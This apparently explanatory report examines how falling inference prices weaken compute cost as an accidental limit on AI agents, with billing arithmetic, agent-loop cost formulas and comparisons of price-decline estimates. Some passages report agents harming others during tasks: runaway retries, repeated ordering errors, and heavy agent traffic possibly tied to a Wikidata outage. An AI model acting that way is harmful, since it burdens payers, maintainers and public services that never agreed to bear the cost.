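# Falling AI inference prices and the cost of compute as a limit on what AI agents do

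## How can the cost of computing limit an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls an AI model, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and acts on the results with little human input. A chatbot answers a question and waits, while an agent repairing software will look through the files, change them, run the tests and try again, sometimes for hours. Each call to the model uses expensive computers that somebody has to pay for, which gives people a reason to start fewer agents and to stop them sooner. Nobody designed this limit as a safety measure, and it is weakening because the price of a given level of AI ability falls about thirteenfold a year.

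Four parties have a stake in what an agent does. The user gives it a task. The payer may be the user, an employer, or the company that supplies the model. That company, the model provider (such as Anthropic or OpenAI), runs the model on its computers and sets the prices. The fourth party is the people and services the agent acts on, such as a volunteer who reads the code it submits, a website it queries, or a public office that receives its application. They usually have no say in whether the agent runs, and they receive none of the money paid for it.

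### What the bill counts

Inference is the process of running a trained model to produce output. Providers bill for it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly three-quarters of an English word. Input tokens are the ones a request supplies to the model, and output tokens are the ones the model generates. Output includes the "reasoning" that many models write before their visible answer, so a two-line reply can cost much more than its length suggests.

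Input and output tokens have different prices, and a third price applies to cached input, which is text the model has already processed in an earlier call. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains the order of the prices by the work involved. Output costs the most because the model has to generate it one token at a time. Cached input costs the least because the provider can reuse earlier work, and fresh input falls in between. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest general model, at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same input and output prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, with cached input at $0.40. Smaller models cost far less. Fresh input to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 starts at $0.10 per million tokens, an eightieth of the Fable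 price.

### One run, pass by pass

A run is one agent's work on one task, from start to stop. In a small example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file of a program. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a request. The surrounding software carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model.

| Pass | What the model reads (input) | What it writes (output) | What the program then does |
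|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tool descriptions, the task | A request to run the tests | Runs them; three fail |
| 2 | All of that, plus the test results | A request to open two files | Opens them |
| 3 | All of that, plus both files | A correction, and a request to run the tests again | Makes the change; all three pass |
| 4 | All of that, plus the new results | A message that the bug is fixed | Ends the run |

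The second column matters most for the bill. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, where the program appends each tool result to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model. The provider charges for all of that text on every pass. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) calls the result a "big pricey context snowball". Caching reduces the cost but doesn't eliminate it, because each new request begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which the provider can bill at the lower cached rate.

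Cost is harder to ignore with an agent than with a chatbot, where a careful user can mostly ignore the price of a question. In Anthropic's worked example, a one-hour coding session with its Claude Opus 5.5 model costs 58 cents, or about 43 cents with caching, including 8 cents for running time. But the example assumes only 50,000 input tokens. Bai and colleagues, who ran agents built on eight different models on 500 real software problems, recorded some runs with millions of input tokens. On average, their agents used over a thousand times as many tokens as an ordinary chat about code.

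### Starting, multiplying, continuing

Cost can limit whether someone starts an agent at all, how many agents run at once, and how long each one continues.

Most simply, cost can determine whether a user starts an agent on a task at all, as with any other purchase. In 2025 Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reported that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and systems of several cooperating agents about fifteen times as many. The company concluded that such systems make economic sense only for tasks valuable enough to cover the extra cost. A user who reasons this way leaves less valuable tasks undone. However, the user has to guess the cost in advance. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases runs of the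 same task differed thirtyfold in the number of tokens used. The user also has to pay for runs that fail.

The user only partly controls how many agents run at once, because an agent can start others, called subagents, to work on pieces of its task. Early versions of Anthropic's research system launched 50 subagents for simple queries. Its engineers then added instructions to use one agent for plain fact-finding, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. Engineers at Microsoft, describing a cost-control system they call TokenOps, calculate the number of model calls in a run by multiplying the number of steps in sequence by the number of subagents working in parallel. With thirty steps and five subagents, a single sentence typed by the user might lead to 150 calls.

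Cost has the least effect on how long a run continues. The run in the example above ended because the model wrote a message that didn't request another tool, and cost played no part. Cost can end a run only if a person or a program compares the spending so far with the value of the task while the agent is still working, and often neither does. Microsoft's engineers describe an agent that gets a poor result from a tool and keeps retrying until it has spent more than the task was worth, though no single call looked wrong.

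Volume is the total number of actions that agents take, and persistence is how long a single run continues before it stops or someone stops it. A thousand agents that each file one form produce a lot of volume but hardly any persistence, while one agent that repeats a failed search all night is persistent but adds little to the total. Price may limit one but not the other. A single form may cost too little for anyone to think about, whereas a night of retries will show up on someone's bill, though perhaps not until the next morning.

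### Limits by accident and limits by decision

The price of inference is an unplanned limit, because it discourages use but exists for other reasons. People also set deliberate limits to restrict what agents do, such as a maximum number of steps, a spending cap, or a rate limit (a provider's ceiling on how many requests a customer may send in a given period). Anthropic's toolkit for building agents has two deliberate limits, one on the number of tool-using passes and one on dollars spent, and both are set to "No limit" by default. Anthropic recommends a budget for agents in regular use, but if a developer changes nothing, the agent's loop continues until the model finishes by itself. Any other limit on that agent probably comes from the developer's reluctance to pay a large bill.

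Unplanned limits of this kind existed before AI agents. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes how contributing to a shared software project used to take real effort. A newcomer had to join a mailing list, learn the project's customs, format the change correctly and argue for it. This effort did not guarantee good work, but it filtered out people with no real interest in the project, along with some who would have been welcome. When AI tools made it possible to generate a contribution in seconds, this unplanned filter disappeared without anyone having to decide to remove it.

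The main reason to distinguish unplanned limits from deliberate ones is that an unplanned limit, such as price, can disappear without a decision, a warning or anyone responsible for replacing it. A cap of 200 steps stays at 200 until someone changes it. Price has one advantage over a cap because it applies by default. It limits careless users who would never think of setting a cap and ill-intentioned users who would refuse to, provided they pay for their own tokens.

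Some limits are partly deliberate and partly set by price. A user may choose a cap of $10 per run, but how much the agent can do within it depends on the price of computing. If the same ability costs a thirteenth as much next year, $10 will buy about thirteen times as many tokens from a model of that ability, so the limit will loosen even if the user never changes the setting.

How much cost limits an agent also depends on who pays. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) describes users who connected OpenClaw, a tool for running agents continuously, to Anthropic's $20-a-month subscriptions. Each extra action cost these users nothing until they reached a usage limit, so the price barely discouraged them, and some kept agents running around the clock. Anthropic bore the cost of the computing, and the heavy use could leave less capacity for other customers. In April 2026, the company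 stopped letting subscriptions cover such tools and moved their users to pay-as-you-go billing. The cost of computing therefore limited these agents only after it led Anthropic to change its rules.

### What the price leaves out

The price of a token usually covers the provider's computers, electricity, staff and profit margin, but not the time of the person who has to read what the agent sends. GitHub says AI has made contributions to open-source software less work to create, but no less work for volunteer maintainers to review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws, each of which took hours to check, after AI-generated reports multiplied.

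The services that agents use also bear computing costs. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, said that heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to a partial outage of its Wikidata Query Service (Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May*, 2026). It also complained that agents' activity drains platforms whose resources are already limited (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026). *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 potential cases of AI-driven surges in demand on public offices in 11 jurisdictions, mostly from models that generate text cheaply.

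An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that place orders for a business. A clerk who misreads a supplier's page makes one bad order, but an agent repeats the error in every order the page influences until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. The losses reach rival suppliers, manufacturers and perhaps workers, none of whom agreed to the arrangement.

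*The Headless Firm* (2026) proposes a fuller account of what an action *a* costs the business behind it:

MC(*a*) = C(*a*) + E[*r*(*a*) · *p*(*a*)]

MC is the marginal cost, or the cost of one more action. C is the cost of computing, *p* is the probability that the agent gets the action wrong, *r* is the cost of such an error, and E is the expected value. The paper argues that for signing a contract or settling a payment, the second term, the expected cost of error, is orders of magnitude larger than the first and does not shrink as computing gets cheaper, so the cost of acting never falls to zero. That seems right for a company that will be held responsible for its agent's mistakes. The argument is much less reassuring when nobody can trace the agent, or when each victim loses too little to pursue a claim. The harm is then just as large, but the second term is close to zero for whoever decides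 whether to act.

Suppose an action costs 50 cents in inference. One user wants a harmless piece of information that is worth only 10 cents to them, so they don't request it. A second expects to gain $5 from a false claim for benefits, so they send it, and an official wastes an hour on it. As a safeguard, the price has stopped the harmless action and let the harmful one through, because it only blocks actions that are worth less to the sender than they cost. A third user is considering a dubious security report with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 reward. That chance is worth 10 cents, so they don't write the report, which saves a maintainer an afternoon. If the price fell by a factor of thirteen, to about 4 cents, all three users would go ahead.

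The third user matters most. Price doesn't deter harmful uses specifically, but much of the nuisance that agents can cause is worth very little to whoever causes it, so the cost of computing may have protected people quite well, even though nobody planned it as a limit. Judging how much it protected them requires evidence of how far cost has limited the number of agents people start and the time they let them run. Another question is what will replace this limit once an action costs almost nothing.

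## How fast has the price of a given level of AI fallen?

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen about thirteenfold a year for the past five years. Their article summarises a longer study, *The Plunging Price of Thought*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Figures for other prices differ without contradicting this estimate. The average price businesses pay for a token only about halved between the spring and autumn of 2026, and the cost of using the best model rose steeply until at least late 2025.

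### Four prices that are easy to confuse

A model's list price, which is what a provider publishes for a million tokens, tends not to change. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models. Most closed models, which only the developer and its partners can run, kept their launch price the whole time they were on sale. In a typical week, providers changed 1.8% of prices for closed models and 5.5% for open models, whose files anyone can download and run. A new closed version often launched at the same price as its predecessor, so a customer who watched a single price list could easily have concluded that AI wasn't getting cheaper.

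Price at fixed ability is the lowest cost, at a given date, of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). If a small new model matches the score of last year's best model for less, the small model's price is used.

The average price per token is what customers spend divided by the tokens they use, so it depends on which models they choose. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the best 2023 models had fallen roughly a thousandfold by late 2025, while the average price per token had stayed about the same because customers had mostly moved on to better models.

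Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of doing a task with the most capable model available at the time rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year up to November 2025. It rose even as tokens got cheaper because the newest models were larger and reasoned at greater length. In their example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Only five to seven models set records on each benchmark, so the estimated rate is rough. Epoch AI argued in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that an expensive new ability may not stay expensive, since the cost of reaching a given level falls quickly afterwards.

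The price of a given level of ability is usually the most useful price for judging what limits agents. Someone who wants an agent to fill in a form needs a model good enough for that task, and gains little by paying for a better one.

### Thirteenfold a year, on average

Epoch's researchers took five benchmarks covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. For each score, they found the lowest cost of reaching it at different dates over the past three years. Roodman and Bye report that this minimum fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to a factor of about 13 a year (1/0.53⁴). The fall was slower for games (a factor of seven to ten a year) and faster for mathematics (16 to 19). Coarser evidence suggests a similar pace back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

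The average combines fast early declines with slower later ones. When models first reach a score, its price falls by 66% a quarter, equivalent to a 75-fold drop a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new level of ability until its rivals catch up, and that fewer savings remain to be made later.

Epoch's main example comes from GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. That is much steeper than Epoch's figure of a thirteenfold annual fall, which would have cut the price about 47-fold over 18 months, to a little over half a cent.

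The slowdown matters for agents because producing much of what floods a maintainer's inbox or a benefits office probably requires only abilities that models have had for years. The dubious security report described earlier is worth 10 cents to its sender. At the slower rate, it would still cost nearly 11 cents to produce after a year, instead of 4, so the sender would hold off a little longer.

### Why other studies find slower falls

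Gundlach and colleagues also measured price at fixed ability, by a different route. They recorded how many tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied them by the cheapest prices on offer at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted an equation:

log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · *t* + ε

The score term accounts for better models costing more (the logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where gains are hardest to compare), *t* is time in years, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. β₂ is therefore the price trend among models with equal scores, and the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The regression excludes any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a cost-conscious customer would not choose it.

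Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on competition mathematics and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They summarise this as five to ten times a year. The margins of error are wide. The 90% confidence interval for mathematics runs from 5 to 26, which easily includes Epoch's figure for that subject, but the interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 2.4 to 11.5, below thirteen.

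Some of the remaining difference arises because their price data end before the cuts of 2026. The mix of ability levels also matters. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Epoch's researchers found a similar pattern when they compared new levels of ability with old ones. Any single average therefore depends on how many recently reached levels it includes.

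In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds a much slower decline. Du sorted 62 published prices from 2020 to 2026 into three market tiers and estimated that the price of an input token halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. Those rates mean prices fell by a factor of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year, respectively. Flagship models showed no clear trend, and time accounted for about 3% of the variation in their prices.

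But Du's tiers group models by their place in the market, and the models in each tier become more capable over time. An economy model from 2026 can do far more than one from 2023, and token prices don't reflect that improvement. The tiers are also partly defined by price, with economy models costing under 50 cents per million input tokens and flagships over $5. When a 40-cent model matches an old flagship, Du's method counts it as another economy model and records no fall in flagship prices. Elsewhere in the same paper, Du compares costs at equal quality and finds a drop of 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025. This averages about a sixfold drop per year, well within the range that Gundlach and colleagues report.

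| Estimate | Price measured | Held constant | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a score | Benchmark score | 13 times on average; 75 when new, 4.7 after two years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark | Benchmark score | 5 to 10 times |
| Du, by quality | Cost at equal quality | Quality score | About 6 times |
| Du, by tier | Input tokens | Market tier | 1.6 to 1.9 times; no clear trend for flagships |

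An older, larger estimate comes from Epoch AI, which found in March 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. That analysis compared prices per token, so it didn't account for reasoning models that need many more tokens to answer the same question. The steepest falls were less than a year old at the time, and Epoch warned that they might not persist.

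### What businesses paid in 2026

Two indexes track the average price paid for tokens. Silicon Data, a company that collects AI market prices, weights each token price by how much customers use it. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and expenses, bases its index on what businesses spend with OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the Silicon Data index had dropped below $1 per million tokens, 54% below its late-May peak of $2.07. Ramp's was 48% below its late-February peak of $1.22. At the same rates over a full year, Silicon Data's index would fall about sevenfold and Ramp's almost threefold, though measuring from a peak overstates how fast both fell. Ramp's *The cost of AI is decreasing* had already recorded a drop from $10 to $2.50 per million tokens in the year to March 2025.

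Part of the 2026 decline came from ordinary price cuts. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% after launch, and Anthropic announced cuts in August, according to *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Customers also switched to cheaper models. The most advanced models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, according to Ramp, as employers began steering staff towards mid-range models by default.

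Switching between models affects the two indexes differently. Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research, attributes part of the fall in the company's index to customers who moved to open models. Ramp's index excludes open models, so it reflects only switching within or between OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, businesses paid an average of 48 cents per million tokens at OpenAI and 90 cents at Anthropic, so each customer who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI lowered the average even if neither company changed its prices.

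Caching lowers the average price per token further, OpenRouter's Chris Clark told Phillips, because cheap cached input makes up much of a long agent run. At the prices of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a million input tokens cost $4.10 if half of them are cached and 98 cents if nine-tenths are, a drop of three-quarters with no change in list prices. The customer may still save nothing, because a long run can raise the cached share by adding cheap tokens to the same number of expensive ones. Whether the whole task gets cheaper is disputed.

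Token price can be a poor guide to a model's ability. According to Ramp, businesses in April 2026 paid an average of $2.31 per million tokens for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and $1.42 for the much newer GPT-5.5. Differences in caching may explain some of that gap, but businesses that stayed with GPT-4o were still paying more per token for a less capable model, and they had to switch to get the savings.

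### Where the fall comes from

Much of the fall in price comes from smaller models. A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the fewer it uses for each token, the less computing the token takes. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and cost $60 per million tokens in 2021. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, a model with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, for 56 cents per million tokens in July 2023. By September 2024, a model with 3 billion parameters did so for 8 cents.

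Developers can get more out of fewer parameters in several ways. One is distillation, in which they train a small model to imitate a large one's outputs, so it gains some of the large model's skill without its running costs. Another is the mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Du cites a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion at a time, which cuts the computing per token about eighteenfold.

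The type of model that has lowered costs most depends on the task. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, found that lightweight models did most to lower the cost of solving basic arithmetic problems, large models did most for questions that require a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models did most for hard mathematics. They also found that common ways of getting better answers from an existing model, such as asking it several times and taking the majority answer, rarely helped enough to justify the extra expense.

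Better serving software lowers the cost of running an existing model, which customers notice only through the price. Providers store the model's parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory, and they process many customers' requests together. They may also use a small model to draft several tokens at a time for the large one to check.

Chips have contributed less than one might expect. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that hardware costs for the same performance fall by 30% a year, which makes inference about 1.4 times cheaper. To isolate the effect of better models and software, they looked only at open models, where competition leaves little profit margin to cut, and then removed the hardware gain. What remained was a fall of about threefold a year. Any further decline among models in general, they attribute to shrinking margins. On their figures the factors multiply as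 follows:

| Benchmark | Better models and software | Cheaper hardware | Competition | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 11.7 |

(The factors are rounded, so their products only approximate the totals.) Du goes further, attributing essentially the entire decline to software and design and none of it to chips. But Du's figure for software and design is a residual, the part of the decline that the measured inputs don't explain, so it could easily include falling profit margins.

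In 2026, hardware costs may even have put upward pressure on token prices. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that the cost of renting GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, rose during the year while token prices fell sharply. Higher rents do not necessarily make inference more expensive, because newer chips do more work per hour, but they make cheap hardware an unlikely explanation for this year's price cuts.

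Competition is the likelier explanation. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies offering inference on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025, with at least ten of them hosting each of the 14 most widely available open models. A host that charges much more than its costs will lose customers to another that offers the same model. Closed models face competition too. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered a reasoning model at 55 cents per million input tokens when OpenAI was charging $15 for its own, and Du takes this as evidence that OpenAI's price had reflected market power more than cost. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI said nearly matched its flagship GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price.

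### Do benchmarks flatter cheap models?

A cheap model that matches an expensive one on a test may still be worse at everything the test leaves out. Its developer may have trained it on similar questions, or the test questions may have leaked into its training text. Customers behave as though the scores miss something. On OpenRouter, open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score, yet Demirer and colleagues found that open models consistently accounted for less than 30% of tokens. Speed, reliability and worries about data could explain some of this, but probably not all of it, given the tenfold difference in price.

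Low scores are especially poor evidence. One of the falls in Epoch AI's 2025 study was a 40-fold yearly drop in the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4 scored 33% on that exam, where guessing among four possible answers earns 25%. The 75% threshold in the newer example is far more demanding.

Even so, a bias in the benchmarks would exaggerate the rate of decline only if it kept growing. Suppose that small models always look better on tests than they are, so that a customer needs a model ten times as expensive to get the ability that the score indicates. Every price in the series is then ten times too low, but the yearly rate of decline is unchanged. For a true fall of fivefold a year to look like thirteenfold, the exaggeration would have to increase 2.6-fold every year. Developers do train harder towards popular tests over time, so some inflation of the rate is plausible, but that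 much every year is harder to believe. Business spending in 2026 also counts against the idea that cheap models are good only at tests. The companies that use AI most have been the quickest to cut their spending, and Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Phillips that fairly cheap models now do a lot of these companies' work.

The evidence is weakest for the kind of work agents do. SWE-bench Verified is the closest benchmark to that work, but Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 data points for it. Their 90% interval runs from a 32-fold annual fall to a slight rise, so the data from that benchmark alone are consistent with no fall in prices. A thirteenfold annual fall is a reasonable estimate for short questions with definite answers, but the rate could well be lower for long, open-ended tasks.

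### Are investors paying part of the bill?

AI companies have raised enormous sums and many lose money, so customers may be paying less than inference costs to supply. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving the model, and that private credit funds the gap. GPU rents have risen while token prices have fallen, which also suggests that prices are subsidized. If so, some of what looks like technical progress is a transfer from investors to users, and it could end when investors are no longer willing to fund it.

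The size of the subsidy is uncertain. Roni Kobrosly, an analyst writing on a personal website, estimated what AI subscriptions would have to cost to earn a healthy profit margin and recover part of the research costs. Light users would pay 1.2 times as much as they do now and heavy users about twice as much, with a $50 monthly bill rising to $101. The estimate relies on several assumptions about costs that the companies don't publish, and it covers only subscriptions, which are a better deal for heavy users than metered prices are.

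A twofold subsidy is small compared with a thirteenfold annual fall in price. To explain the whole trend, the subsidy would have to grow thirteenfold every year. A company charging the full cost today would have to charge a thirteenth of it next year and a 169th the year after, even as usage grew. Open-model prices also weigh against this explanation. In the data of Gundlach and colleagues, the price of a given level of ability fell more than fourfold a year among open models, although many of the companies hosting them compete on price with an identical product and have no captive customers from whom to recover losses later. Some of these hosts do have investors, however, who could be covering their losses.

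The objection applies more to the price cuts of 2026 than to the five-year trend. Competition can reduce profit margins to zero, and investors can fund losses for a while, but neither can keep lowering prices at the same rate. The roughly threefold yearly gain from better models and software is the part of the decline most likely to continue. If the subsidies ended and prices doubled overnight, the cost of computing would briefly become a tighter limit on agents again. A user paying by the token would be back at the old price in a little over three months if prices then fell thirteenfold a year, and in about eight months if they fell threefold a year.

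## Do agents' tasks get cheaper when tokens do?

The cost of an agent's task would fall in line with token prices if the task used the same number of tokens every year, but that number changes. Newer models may reason for longer before they act, and people give them longer tasks, so a task can cost more even as each token costs less. Researchers disagree about which effect has been stronger, partly because the cost of a run grows much faster than the number of steps.

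### A run of 50 calls

Suppose an agent calls its model 50 times to finish a task. The first call sends 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and the task itself. Each call adds 2,000 tokens to the record, of which the model writes 500 and a tool returns 1,500. Because every call resends the whole record, the second call sends 12,000 tokens and the fiftieth sends 108,000. Over the run, the model reads 2.95 million tokens and writes only 25,000.

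Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, which it sells for long coding jobs. At those prices, the input costs $11.80 and the output $0.50, so the run costs $12.30, or about 25 cents a call. OpenAI lists the same prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.20 and $1.20 per million, the run costs about $0.62, or 1.25 cents a call.

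These prices are for models of different strength, so the twentyfold gap between them is not a fall in price. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes Luna as roughly equivalent to the "nano" models in earlier GPT-5 families. A weaker model may need more attempts to finish the same task. Without caching, Luna would lose its whole price advantage if it needed nearly 200 calls for a task that Opus finished in 50, partly because OpenAI doubles the input price for any call that sends more than 272,000 tokens.

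### Why the bill outgrows the run

For a run of *n* calls that starts with *S* tokens and adds *m* tokens per call, of which the model writes *w*, the cost without caching is

C = *P* · [*nS* + *m* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2] + *Q* · *nw*

where *P* is the price of an input token and *Q* the price of an output token. The term with *n*(*n* − 1)/2 counts the rereading. In a 50-call run, the model reads the first addition to the record 49 times, the second 48 times, and so on. This part grows with the square of the number of calls, and it supplies 2.45 million of the 2.95 million input tokens in the example. *The Harness Effect* (2026) derives the same pattern for agents in businesses and cites a ratio of about 100 input tokens to every output token. In the example the ratio is 118 to 1.

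Doubling the run to 100 calls more than triples its cost on Opus, from $12.30 to $44.60. The first call costs 5 cents and the hundredth costs 84 cents.

Caching greatly reduces these costs. Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store new text in the cache for Opus 5.5 and $0.20 per million to read it back. If every call reads the earlier record from the cache, the 50-call run costs $1.61, or about 3 cents a call. That includes 57 cents for reading 2.84 million stored tokens, 54 cents for storing 108,000 new ones and 50 cents for output.

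| Length of run | Caching | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 calls | No | $12.30 | $0.62 |
| 50 calls | Yes | $1.61 | $0.11 |
| 100 calls | No | $44.60 | $2.24 |
| 100 calls | Yes | $4.18 | $0.33 |

Caching lowers the price of resending the record, but that cost still grows with the square of the number of calls. On Opus, cache reads make up 35% of the cached bill at 50 calls and 51% at 100. Bai and colleagues similarly divided the runs of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, into phases from setup to final checks and found that cache reads were the largest cost in every phase. The discount also depends on how soon the agent makes its next call, since Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes. If a slow test keeps the agent waiting longer than that before its fortieth call, resending the record costs 44 cents instead of about 3.

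Epoch AI estimates that the token price for a given level of ability falls thirteenfold a year. After such a fall, the uncached run on Opus would cost 95 cents, but a run of about 194 calls, not quite four times as long, would bring the cost back to $12.30. With caching, it would take about 274 calls to cancel out the same price cut. People who respond to cheaper tokens by giving agents longer tasks can therefore pay as much per task as before.

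The number of calls is also the hardest part of the formula to know in advance. Bai and colleagues asked eight models to estimate their own token use before starting a task. The estimates correlated only weakly with actual use (0.39 at best) and were usually too low, especially for input tokens. Experts' estimates of how long a problem would take a programmer didn't predict token use well either. About 11% of the problems they expected to take more than an hour used fewer tokens than the average problem they expected to take under 15 minutes.

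A cheap trial run makes a task's cost easier to predict. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gave agents the same coding problems with different instructions, ranging from the raw output of a failing test to a description that included the fix. After one trial costing eleven cents, the typical error in predicting a problem's cost under all the other instructions was 36%, compared with 161% without a trial. A company that runs similar tasks every day can therefore learn their cost cheaply, while a person starting a one-off task is mostly guessing.

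### Do newer models use more tokens?

As AI models have taken on harder tasks, they have used far more tokens per task. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that the number of tokens a leading model generates in a task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years, or roughly fivefold a year, while the models became 4,000 times larger. But the tasks also became much longer. GPT-2, at the start of the period, could manage only software tasks that take a person a few seconds, and by the end leading models could often manage tasks that take a person a few hours.

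One reason for the growth is reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. Ord argues that it improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. If so, the gains add to the cost of each use, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers.

The cost of a task can rise or fall from one model to the next. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30% to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6, although their token prices were identical. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* reports that the model uses fewer tokens per task than Opus 5, has lower prices, and costs about 40% less to run on typical work. Most of that saving may come from the lower prices. For the same number of tokens, the cached 50-call run would have cost $2.72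 on Opus 5 and costs $1.61 on Opus 5.5, a drop of 41%.

The choice of model matters at least as much as its release date. On the same coding problems, Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. The gap remained on the 230 problems that all eight models solved, so it wasn't caused by some models persevering with problems that others had failed. Using more tokens also didn't reliably improve the results. When an agent attempted the same problem four times, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The most expensive attempts contained much more rereading and re-editing of the same files.

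### Ord's hourly rates

Ord made the best-known attempt to measure how the cost of agents' work is changing, using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on half of the tasks that take a software engineer two hours. Horizons have grown exponentially for years, and Ord asked whether the cost of each hour of that work had grown as well.

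Ord defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at its time horizon, divided by the length of the horizon. The horizon is measured in hours of human work, though the agent may need only minutes. If the cost of tasks grows no faster than their length, the hourly cost does not rise and agents remain at least as competitive with people as before. If cost grows faster, the best agents become less competitive even as their horizons lengthen. Ord compared that outcome to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible at a price few would pay.

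METR could not simply provide the costs, because its total bill may be many times what a result required. It wants to know the best a model can do, so it lets agents continue until their results stop improving, and sometimes far longer. Ord instead used a chart, published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, that plots the horizon each model reaches against spending per task.

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord found the cheapest such line that touched the model's curve. The model's hourly cost is lowest at the point where they touch, which he calls the sweet spot. Past it, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by less than 10%. He also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

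| Worker | Where on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human engineer | Cheapest point | $120 |

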